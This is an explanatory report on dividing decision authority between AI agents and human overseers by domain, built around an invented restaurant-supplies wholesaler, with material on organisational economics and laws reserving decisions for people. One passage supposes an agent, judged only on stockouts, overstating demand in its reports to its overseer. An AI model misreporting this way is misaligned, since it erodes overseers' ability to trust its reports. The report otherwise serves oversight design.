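# Dividing Authority Between AI Agents and Human Overseers by Domain

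## What it means to divide authority by domain

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can place an order, change a price on a website or write to a supplier. An organisation that uses one must decide which actions the agent may take on its own. One way is to divide authority by domain, which means the organisation sorts its decisions into kinds, gives some kinds to the agent outright, and keeps the others for people.

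Firms draw the line in quite different places. Many would keep supplier negotiations for people, but *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) cites Pactum AI, whose agents automate a long tail of these negotiations for large firms such as Walmart.

### A wholesaler with four domains

Everything that follows uses one example, an invented wholesaler that sells gloves, paper towels and takeaway boxes to restaurants. It is simpler than a real firm, with a single agent, four kinds of decision and two people.

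| Domain | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | The agent | $5,000 per order; the operations manager decides anything larger |
| Pricing | The agent | Within 5% of list price; the operations manager decides anything further out |
| Supplier terms | The operations manager | None |
| Payments | The bookkeeper | None |

Each row is a *domain*, a class of decisions that the firm treats as one unit when it assigns authority. For each domain, the firm assigns a *decision right*, the recognised power to settle a matter without anyone else's approval. The four rows together make up the *division of authority*. The operations manager is also the *overseer*, a person who holds decision rights over some domains and is accountable for how the division works.

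Having a role in a task does not by itself give a participant the right to make decisions about it. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, treat authority as specific to each action, so a participant may be allowed to propose something but not to approve or stop it. In their example, a critic agent in a research system may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to halt it. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that worked unattended to prepare payments for a bookkeeper to release would have plenty of autonomy but no authority to release them.

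No table can cover every decision. Suppose a customer asks the wholesaler to store some goods for a month. Somebody has to answer, but the request doesn't fall under orders, prices, supplier terms or payments. *Residual authority* is the right to decide whatever the written division does not mention. At the wholesaler, the operations manager holds it, but the agent could hold it instead. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, note that company directors have wide powers, while the shareholders they act for have formal authority only over specific issues, such as a merger or the election of directors. If the agent held residual authority as directors do, it would have much more power, even with the same four rows in the table.

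On an ordinary day, the agent and the staff rarely need to consult each other. Early in the morning, the agent reads yesterday's sales and orders $3,200 of paper towels and $1,850 of detergent. A competitor has cut its price for gloves, so the agent lowers the wholesaler's from $60 a case to $58.20, which is 3% below list. It then calculates that the firm needs $7,400 of takeaway boxes before a holiday weekend. This is the only order over its limit, so it writes up the order and the operations manager approves it after lunch. That afternoon, the glove supplier asks her by phone for payment in 10 days instead of 30, and she refuses. The bookkeeper pays nine invoices.

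### Formal and real authority

The table records *formal authority*, the right to decide under the rules. *Real authority* is effective control over decisions, which someone else can hold. Aghion and Tirole, who drew this distinction, attribute the gap to information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because if she overruled him without knowing what he knows, she would probably pick something worse.

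Their model makes this exact. A principal (the boss) and an agent (in their paper, a human subordinate) must choose one project from several that look alike at the start, some of them very bad. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Each pays a cost that rises with the probability. The principal's favourite project earns her *B*. The agent's favourite earns her, on average, only α*B*, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If the principal holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

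*u*ₚ = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α*B* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

The first term covers the case where she is informed and chooses the option she prefers. The second covers the case where only the agent is informed, so she "rubber-stamps" his proposal and he has real authority without formal authority. The last term is the cost of her own investigation. If neither is informed, they do nothing and earn nothing.

The wholesaler's agent's judgement can settle most of the orders above $5,000, even though the operations manager approves every one that goes out. Suppose she looks closely enough to form her own view of one in five of these orders, and the agent is well informed about nine in ten. Her judgement then settles 20% of them and the agent's settles 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and no order goes out.

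The other half of the model is about effort. The subordinate gains from finding things out only when his boss has not found them out herself, so the more closely she supervises him, the less he investigates. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving away formal authority is that the boss gets more initiative in return for losing control. It is doubtful that much of this applies to software. An ordering agent reads the sales figures whether or not anyone is going to overrule it, and it does not work for the perks and career prospects that motivate the subordinate in the paper. The part about information applies easily. Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority shifts to the subordinate when, among other conditions, the boss has too much to supervise or decisions are too urgent to investigate. A person who supervises a fast agent is likely to face both conditions.

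All of this is theoretical and supported by illustrations rather than data, but Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in research. They argue that whoever selects the hypotheses and evidence a decision-maker sees can shape the decision without having the right of final approval. In their view, human approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

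### Approving, sharing and dividing

Division by domain is one of three arrangements that are easy to run together.

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every action. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Te'eni, Nakash and Drori for a research workflow with human oversight at every stage. The person always keeps formal authority but may well lose real authority, for the reason just given, and this becomes more likely as the number of approvals grows.

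Alternatively, a person and a machine can share a single task. An early example is instrument landing around 1950, which Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) describe in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. An onboard computer continually calculated how the pilot should bank and pitch to stay on the approach path, and the pilot flew accordingly. In such cases the designer chooses a *level of automation*, meaning how much of the task the machine does.

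Another way to divide authority is to let each side decide alone in its own domains. Fitts and colleagues found this arrangement on the railways, which had long before assigned people to keep traffic moving and automatic machines to do most of the watching for collisions. Nobody has to approve each stop signal. The two jobs still affect each other, because when a train has to halt, the traffic behind it waits.

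The wholesaler uses this last arrangement for most of its business and falls back on approval for large orders and unusual prices.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide work between people and machines, a field called function allocation, since a 1951 report for the American Air Navigation Development Board. Ten psychologists wrote the report, with Paul Fitts as editor, and it is famous for its list of what humans and machines each did better. They judged that humans surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively,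 computing, and doing many things at once. The psychologists added that they could not foresee what machines people would later build, and several of the human advantages they listed would be hard to defend now.

Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side performs it better. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it as a rough theory that captures the most important regularity in automation. They also report critics' objections that the list is static and ignores the organisation around the task. Dekker and Woods went further and rejected the question of who does what, arguing that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses to compare. A machine that takes over part of a job changes what the people around it have to be good at. De Winter and Dodou also note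 that the list does not model the connections between functions, an omission that matters more for dividing authority by domain.

A less famous passage of the report comes closer to division by domain. Fitts and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, and should do so near where the information arises. Pilots know their own fuel, altitude and icing, so they should make on-the-spot decisions about the flight. Ground controllers know the weather, schedules and traffic over a wide area, so they should plan the flow. Fitts and colleagues were thus using information as a basis for assigning authority 46 years before Aghion and Tirole. However, they divide authority only between humans, and they offer the principle as a general rule with very little research behind it.

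Later work mostly turned to dividing authority within a single task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes how designers had traditionally assigned a task either to the human or to the machine, and how researchers had begun to discuss intermediate levels of automation, meant to keep the operator involved and aware of what was going on. One well-known scale has ten levels, from fully manual to a system that leaves the human out entirely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and allows each stage its own level. For instance, an ordering system could collect sales data without human help but leave the choice of quantity to a buyer.

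This is more precise, and it may be most of what the designer of a cockpit or control room needs. But a level only describes how a person and a machine share one function. If the wholesaler placed stock ordering near the top of the scale and payments near the bottom, it would still not have settled who decides on an order that changes when a payment is due.

### One order, three domains

*Coupling* is the degree to which the best decision in one domain depends on decisions in another. Ordering and pricing are tightly coupled at the wholesaler, since the right number of cases to buy depends on the price it plans to charge. Trumpler and colleagues observe that firms often make supply-chain decisions about procurement, inventory and transport locally, although each one affects the whole network. They also ran AI agents through the beer distribution game, a simulation in which each stage of a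 supply chain orders from the stage above it. More autonomy was associated with somewhat better results for the stages further from the customer and worse results for those nearer. The association was weak and came from a game, so it suggests only that the same degree of independence can help in one part of a supply chain and hurt in another.

An obvious remedy for coupling is to give one holder authority over all the coupled domains. The start-up Andon Labs has tried this with two AI agents, which Duet describes in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*. Mona runs a café in Stockholm and Luna runs a shop in San Francisco, and both handle prices, stock, suppliers and hiring. Luna's shop took more than $1,000 in its first four days, but Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Duet blames unclear boundaries and weak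 oversight. That may be right, but she describes no comparable café with clearer boundaries, and a manager who buys the wrong ingredients is still acting within her authority. The case does show that a single holder can make inconsistent decisions in two coupled domains, so dividing authority is not the only cause of such inconsistency.

Dividing authority adds a problem when coupled domains have different holders. The morning after the phone call, the glove supplier's ordering site offers 10% off the usual $45 a case for 120 cases, with payment due in 10 days. The order would save $540, and its total of $4,860 is under the agent's limit, so a check on order size would let it through. The wholesaler needs gloves, and the order is fine as a stock order. But by accepting, the agent would agree to the terms that the operations manager refused the day before, and the bookkeeper would have to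 find the money 20 days sooner than she had planned. This is a *cross-domain action*, which is an action or sequence of actions with effects in more than one domain.

Dividing authority by domain raises three questions. The first is who should hold which decisions. The firm might let the agent accept new terms on small orders, or it might reserve every order from this supplier for a person, and it needs a reason to prefer one to the other. The second is what should happen when an action crosses a domain boundary. The agent could decline the offer, ask the operations manager, or ask both her and the bookkeeper, and the offer may expire while it waits. The third is whether the boundary stays where the firm set it. Suppose the operations manager likes the $540 and approves the order, then approves the next five like it without reading them. The table has not changed, but the agent now sets the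 terms with that supplier. This is called *drift*, a change in who really decides that nobody has formally approved.

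## Drawing the boundaries between domains

The wholesaler's four domains look natural because they match familiar jobs, but somebody chose them, and other boundaries were possible. A firm can draw its own in four steps. It lists the decisions that its people and software actually make, notes who makes each one and on what information, marks which decisions depend on each other, and cuts where the dependence is weakest.

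### The decision inventory

The list of decisions should come from about a month of orders, invoices, price changes and emails. Job descriptions are a worse source because they leave out the small decisions that nobody thought to assign. Part of the wholesaler's list might look like this.

| Decision | Who makes it now | On what information |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases to reorder | The agent | Sales, stock count |
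| What price to charge | The agent | List price, competitors' websites |
| Which brand to send when the usual one runs out | The agent | Stock count, the customer's past orders |
| Whether to accept a supplier's terms | The operations manager | Phone calls, memory of past dealings |
| Which invoices to pay today | The bookkeeper | Due dates, bank balance |

The wholesaler's division of authority does not cover the choice of substitute brands. Formally, that choice belongs to the operations manager, who decides anything not assigned to someone else. But the agent confirms customers' orders overnight, and it has picked the substitutes since the firm installed it.

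Identifying who decides in each domain is harder than it looks. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that a firm keeps five descriptions of itself, and that each can indicate a different decision-maker. They cover its roles and informal influence, business vocabulary, written procedures, software permissions, and the outside conditions it has to track. Different teams maintain these descriptions on different schedules, so they become inconsistent.

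Shariff's main illustration is a pricing policy at a consumer-goods company. A country manager may approve discounts of up to 10% of list price, a regional director must approve anything larger, and above 25% finance must sign off as well. In practice, the sales teams still take hard cases to the previous regional director, whom they trust. The pricing system still lists that person as the approver and would block the new director. Staff agree urgent discounts in conversation or by email and log them afterwards, so the log records events in the wrong order. If the company set up a pricing agent from the system's permissions, it would build the outdated arrangement into the agent. Shariff invented this case to explain the framework. It makes it plausible that the person who decides can differ between documents, systems and practice, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

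Shariff proposes identifying who actually makes a decision by comparing the approver on record with the emails around the decision, mapping who communicates with whom, and asking staff whom they would consult on a borderline case. Nobody has yet tested these methods as measures of authority, and Shariff acknowledges that the mapping also raises privacy problems. A firm of the wholesaler's size would probably learn most of what it needs by asking staff.

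The information column needs equal care, because the person who holds the information is not always the one who decides. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) describes company knowledge as scattered across software, manual documents and tacit expertise, mostly in forms designed for people to use. For example, the agent could not use what the operations manager knows about her suppliers unless she wrote it down, and she might not think to write down the part that matters.

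### Marking what depends on what

Rough ratings are enough to show which decisions are coupled. Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, surveyed department managers at a large Japanese retailer about how much coordination each of their tasks needed. A firm can ask how much coordination each pair of decisions needs. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 (no dependence) to 3 (strong dependence).

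| | Reorder quantity | Selling price | Substitute brand | Supplier terms | Invoices to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder quantity | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Selling price | 3 | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Substitute brand | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier terms | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 3 |
| Invoices to pay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | – |

Counting each pair once, the ratings add up to 13. A boundary between the first three decisions and the last two cuts links totaling only 3, and any other division of the five into two groups cuts more. This boundary also separates the agent's work from the staff's. The wholesaler draws a second boundary between supplier terms and payments, although they are tightly coupled, because a person who both agreed the terms and released the money could defraud the firm more easily.

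The case for drawing boundaries where interactions are weak goes back to Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, each room has an almost even temperature after several hours, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

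Simon described the building with a table of numbers, each giving the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. When he grouped the cubicles by room, all the large numbers fell into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks was zero or very small. In a system like this, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building. Simon thought departmental boundaries worked much like the walls between rooms.

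The second property is the useful one for dividing authority. The bookkeeper needs to see the week's total, not each order for paper towels, because the total determines how much cash she will have for invoices. Where the link across a boundary is weak, a budget or a weekly figure can often replace case-by-case approval.

This method can go wrong in a few ways. A rating is an average, and a low average can hide a rare strong link. Orders and supplier terms get a 1 because most orders have no effect on the terms, but the discounted glove order would have changed them outright, and no one could have predicted that from the weekly totals. Some domains also connect to nearly everything. Simon had to make an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy, and cash may be just as connected in a small firm. He also wondered whether the world looks hierarchical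 partly because people fail to notice the parts that are not. Similarly, someone who goes through the inventory department by department could overlook the links between departments and conclude that they are weak.

Ratings from before the agent arrived may be too low as well. In a theoretical model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, find that relying on AI predictions makes decisions vary more, which causes problems when decisions interact. For example, a bookkeeper who had nothing to track when a buyer ordered 100 cases of gloves every month has to keep track when an agent orders 60 one month and 150 the next. Making tasks independent reduces the problem, but Agrawal and colleagues add that the firm then loses the gains from coordinating decisions. It makes sense to rate the links again once the agent has been working for a while.

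### What to cut by

The ratings show which decisions belong together, but the firm still has to describe the boundary in terms that people and software can apply. It can do so in several ways.

| Cut by | A rule the wholesaler could use | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent decides stock orders | One order can also settle supplier terms |
| Resource | The agent controls the stock system and the bookkeeper controls the bank account | An order creates a debt before anyone touches the bank account |
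| Kind of action | The agent may read and write, but only a person may send, spend or delete | A delivery query and the acceptance of a contract both count as sending |
| Money threshold | The agent decides orders up to $5,000 | A cheap order can carry expensive conditions |
| Stage of the decision | The agent proposes and the operations manager chooses | Her choice is only as good as the options she sees |

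Dividing domains by subject follows the ratings most closely, and staff understand it without training. But software cannot always tell which subject an action belongs to. A message to the glove supplier, for example, could concern a late delivery, a price or both.

Resources and kinds of action are much easier for a computer to recognise. Software permissions commonly take this form, with separate rights to read, change or delete a file. Sorting by kind of action also corresponds very roughly to how hard a mistake is to undo, but it ignores what the action is about. If the wholesaler barred its agent from sending anything, a person would have to forward every routine delivery query, but if it allowed all sending, the agent could agree to a year's contract by email. Reading can also cause harm, since an agent that has read the customer list can repeat it in a later message.

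Money thresholds are popular because they are simple. In an earlier example from Weigand, Johannesson and Andersson, which Shariff mentions, a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. A threshold works well if the amount is a good measure of what is at stake, but it was not for the glove order. The amount may also be ambiguous. In Shariff's pricing case, Sales calculates a discount from the list price and Finance calculates it from the invoice price after standard terms, so they can disagree about whether a deal has crossed 10%. The wholesaler could have the same problem with its 5% limit. If the agent sells gloves at $57 against a list price of $60, it is just within the limit. A customer who also takes a standing 4% discount for prompt payment will pay $54.72, which is 8.8% below list.

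Dividing authority by stage is attractive because it keeps a person in every decision. It is also the division most likely to separate formal from real authority, for the reason Aghion and Tirole gave. If the agent shows the operations manager three possible orders, all from the same supplier, she may choose freely among them without learning that another supplier was cheaper.

None of these ways of dividing authority is good enough by itself, and most firms will want to combine them. The wholesaler divides authority by subject and adds a money threshold within two subjects. It would do better to limit the kind of action too, by letting the agent place orders of up to $5,000 only on the supplier's existing terms, which would have caught the glove order.

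### How much coupling a boundary can carry

Wherever the boundary is drawn, some decisions in one domain will depend on decisions in the other. Whether the boundary is still worth having depends on how much the AI agent and the human overseer each know that the other does not. The illustrative calculation below is original to this report.

Suppose the agent decides how many cases of gloves to order next month, *x*, while the operations manager decides how many the firm will promise the supplier to buy, *y*. The agent sees the sales figures, which point to an order of *a*. The operations manager hears from the supplier, and what she hears points to a promise of *b*. All four numbers are differences from a normal month. The two signals *a* and *b* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The firm's loss is

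(*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)² + *k*(*x* − *y*)²

The first two terms penalize departures from what each side knows. The third penalizes a mismatch between the order and the promise, and *k* measures the coupling. When *k* is 1, a mismatch carries the same penalty as an equally large departure from either signal.

With pooled information, the best order is [(1 + *k*)*a* + *kb*] / (1 + 2*k*), the best promise is the same formula with *a* and *b* swapped, and no arrangement can do better. If the two sides decide separately without talking, the agent can't predict the promise and should assume a normal month, so it should order only *a* / (1 + *k*). At *k* = 1, that is half of what the sales figures suggest. The operations manager should treat *b* the same way. If both ignore the coupling, they follow their own signals exactly and the whole loss comes from the mismatch. Finally, one side could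 make both decisions while seeing only its own signal.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled information | 2*k* / (1 + 2*k*) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Split, each side allows for the coupling | 2*k* / (1 + *k*) | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Split, both sides ignore the coupling | 2*k* | 0.20 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| One side controls both, seeing only its own signal | 1 + *k* / (1 + 2*k*) | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.45 |

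With weak coupling, splitting the decisions causes almost no loss, while single control loses about six times as much because it throws away half the information. As the coupling *k* grows, the two losses get closer. Setting them equal gives *k*² − 2*k* − 1 = 0, so splitting is better until *k* reaches 1 + √2, or about 2.41. If both sides ignore the coupling, single control is better once *k* passes about 0.64. Splitting therefore remains the better choice up to nearly four times as much coupling when the people and agents on either side of the boundary allow for each other.

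The figure of 2.41 assumes that both signals are equally informative. If the operations manager's signal hardly varies, she rarely learns anything the agent could not have assumed. At *k* = 1, the agent would do better deciding alone once the variance of her signal fell below a third of the variance of the agent's signal. This is one reason to fill in the information column honestly, since a domain whose holder has no special knowledge is a weak candidate for a separate boundary.

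The model omits conflicting goals, communication between the two sides, and errors, all of which matter in practice. For example, a real agent may misread the sales figures, or a real manager may mishear the supplier.

Sharing even a little information across the boundary makes a large difference. If the operations manager sees the agent's order before she makes her promise, the expected loss becomes *k* / (1 + 2*k*) + *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 0.83 at *k* = 1 and 1.29 at *k* = 5. This is lower than the loss under simultaneous decisions or single control for every value of *k*. Two sides with a shared goal can therefore keep separate domains even when their decisions are quite tightly coupled, if one decides first and the other can see the result.

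### Adding conflicting goals and communication

Economists call a problem like this a team problem, because the people in it have different information but the same aim. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses the same form of loss but drops the assumption of a common aim. Two division managers each know their own local conditions. Under decentralisation, they exchange messages and then each makes one decision. Under centralisation, they send messages to a headquarters manager, who knows only what they report and makes both decisions for the good of the whole firm. The messages cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them.

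Each manager puts a weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's. At λ = ½ he cares about both equally, and at λ = 1 only about his own. The importance of coordination is δ, which corresponds to *k*/2 in the calculation above.

Alonso and colleagues show that even a strong need for coordination does not always favour headquarters, because managers exaggerate in their reports to it. Headquarters wants a compromise between the divisions, so a manager who reports his situation truthfully will get a decision that is too moderate for him, and he exaggerates to compensate. The more coordination matters, the less headquarters responds to local reports, so he exaggerates more and headquarters learns less. When the two managers communicate with each other instead, a greater need for coordination reduces exaggeration. If a mismatch would seriously harm both, each has more reason to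 listen to the other, and so less reason to exaggerate.

Managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the gap closes as coordination becomes more important. Decentralisation therefore performs better at every finite level of coordination need if the managers' bias, λ, is above ½ and below 17/28 (about 0.61). It also performs better at any level of bias if the need for coordination is small enough. Centralisation performs better only when the bias and the need for coordination are both large.

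Taking turns is also less attractive when goals conflict. The manager who goes first follows his own conditions more closely, knowing that the other will have to adjust. If the managers are at all biased, centralisation beats taking turns once coordination matters enough. But Alonso and colleagues note that taking turns is still better than giving one division both decisions.

It is unclear how far this applies to software. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the main theories of decision rights largely predate modern AI and do not consider an AI model as one of the decision-makers. But if the wholesaler judged its agent only by how often gloves ran out, the agent would have something like a high λ and might overstate demand in its reports to the operations manager. The lesson about headquarters is safer to apply. Moving a decision up to a person does not move the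 information with it, and she may have to rely on worse reports than the two sides would have given each other.

Dessein and colleagues tested a related theory with their retail data, which covered 189 department managers at twelve stores around Tokyo. Using the 168 usable responses, they counted how many of fifteen tasks each manager's job included. Five tasks, including marketing, customer service and e-commerce, needed far more coordination than average, and the company was less likely to assign these to department managers. The other ten tasks included pricing and personnel management.

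Companies delegated more tasks to managers with more volatile sales when the work needed only moderate coordination, but fewer when it needed a lot. In the second case, according to an American Economic Association summary, delegation fell by roughly 10% when demand uncertainty went from low to high. Dessein and colleagues explain this with a model in which headquarters has some information of its own, unlike in Alonso and colleagues' model. A central manager who knows a little about every department can then adjust them all together, while a department manager who knows a lot about one can only adjust that one. The effect was different when local facts were hard to learn. Companies delegated more to department managers who had more experience than their superiors, and so probably knew things their superiors did not, with no clear sign that the need for coordination changed this.

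These are correlations from one company, and they describe how it assigned tasks to people, not whether the assignment raised profits. They do suggest that a firm should not hand a domain to an agent merely because conditions in it change quickly. Sales of paper towels may vary unpredictably from week to week, but if little else depends on them, the wholesaler can leave the orders to the agent. Demand for takeaway boxes before a holiday weekend is just as unpredictable, but the order also affects prices, cash and the next negotiation with the supplier, so it needs someone who can see all of these at once.

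## Deciding which domains go to agents and which to people

When a firm assigns its domains to agents or people, it should start with the decisions it is not free to give to agents. For the rest, it can ask how clear the right answer usually is, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could catch and undo the mistake, and how the people working alongside the agent will respond.

### Decisions that law or policy reserves for people

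Dismissal is the clearest recent example. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

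The Act reserves less for people than its nickname suggests. The reviewer may corroborate the software's output with the same data that produced it, so a manager could probably comply by reading the error log that the software scored and agreeing with the score. The decision would formally be hers, but the software's score could largely determine it. The Act also leaves out hiring, promotion and job assignments. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered them, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

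California has also reserved some professional decisions for people. Under AB 1979, hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Another new law bars lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more kinds of decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit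 score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even if the lender formally makes the final decision.

The European Commission has proposed new wording for Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the plan, argues that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies until the two sides agree on a new text.

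The EU AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them (Article 14). This makes oversight possible but leaves most decisions open to automation. The EU postponed this duty through an amending law adopted on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

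Governments reserve some decisions for people by policy rather than by law. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty obliges either country to honour that statement. It also covered only the final decision, so either country could honour it and still use AI to analyse the warnings a president might act on.

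None of these rules covers the wholesaler's four domains, which concern goods and suppliers, but the agent could still contribute to a decision reserved for people. For example, its stock counts might show that one warehouse worker's shelves are short every week. From July 2027, a firm in California will not be allowed to dismiss him based on those counts alone.

### How clear the answer is and what a mistake costs

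*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, proposes sorting the remaining decisions by ambiguity and risk. *Ambiguity* is how far the data allow more than one reasonable answer. *Risk* is how much harm a wrong decision would do, including how hard it would be to reverse. The briefing draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

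| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | *Routine*: automate. At One NZ, an agent turns marketers' requests into lists of customers. | *Consequential*: automate within strict limits, and have people handle exceptions. Agents upgrade customers' plans. |
| High ambiguity | *Exploratory*: let people experiment with AI and judge the results. Agents draft marketing content. | *Strategic*: people decide, with analysis from AI. Agents recommend how to manage the network's use of power. |

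Under this scheme, a high-risk decision can still go to an agent. One NZ's agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, and some can act on a customer's account. The company's leaders set a rule that it must never get a price wrong for a customer, then used the rule to work out which interactions needed a person. They concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it.

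A decision can also move from one cell to another. One NZ's marketers began by having agents draft content, which is low risk because a person can fix a bad draft before customers see it. They are now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, and MIT CISR counts this as a shift to strategic decisions. The subject is still marketing, so the added risk presumably comes from removing the person who read the drafts. A firm that rates a decision as low risk should therefore note which human checks it is assuming.

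People keep some responsibilities even for routine decisions. MIT CISR divides a decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the outcome. In routine cases, a person owns the process and watches for patterns. One NZ does not deploy an agent unless a named business owner answers for its results. For an agent that reconciles financial records, the owner was the chief financial officer.

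The evidence for the matrix consists of executives' accounts of their own companies, and One NZ approved the material about itself. MIT CISR does not compare firms that assign decisions this way with firms that don't. People using the matrix also rate decisions one at a time, so they would class the discounted glove order as routine unless somebody had already noticed its effect on supplier terms.

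### Whether the firm can catch a mistake and undo it

A mistake does less harm if somebody notices it in time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when delegating it, including its complexity, its cost and how far success is a matter of taste. The two most useful here are *verifiability*, which is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result, and *reversibility*, which is how far anyone can undo the effects. For example, an agent can delete a draft email but can't reverse the effects of sending it to somebody outside the firm.

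The three Google DeepMind researchers propose a procedure called contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps breaking the task into smaller parts until each part can be verified with an available check.

Suppose the operations manager wants to hand an agent the whole relationship with the glove supplier. Nobody could check whether the agent had managed it well in any given week. She can instead hand over tasks whose results she can check, such as comparing invoices with agreed prices, listing late deliveries and drafting letters. She can keep the decision whether to accept payment in 10 days, because its effect on the relationship may take a year to appear.

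Every split creates a new boundary, and when the parts are tightly coupled, the drawbacks of that boundary may outweigh the benefit of easier checking. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiments, so they don't measure these drawbacks, and it is unknown how often real work divides this neatly.

Verifiability and reversibility matter most in combination. In an invented example, the agent gets one stock order in 50 wrong, and an evening check catches nine out of ten mistakes. Cancelling a wrong order costs $20, and an uncaught one costs $400, so the expected loss is 0.02 × (0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $400), or $1.16 per order. Now suppose the agent gets only one payment in 500 wrong, but each mistake sends $2,000 to an account from which the bank can't recover it. The expected loss is 0.002 × $2,000, or $4 per payment, even if someone notices the same evening. That is over three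 times the expected loss per order, although the agent is ten times as accurate with payments.

Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent hold standing permission for low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, it would get permission only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They also accept that some tasks are so short, certain and unimportant that the burden of these controls would outweigh their benefit.

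### What people want to keep

A firm may also want to know which work people would rather keep. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each participant saw one random scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task the participant would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

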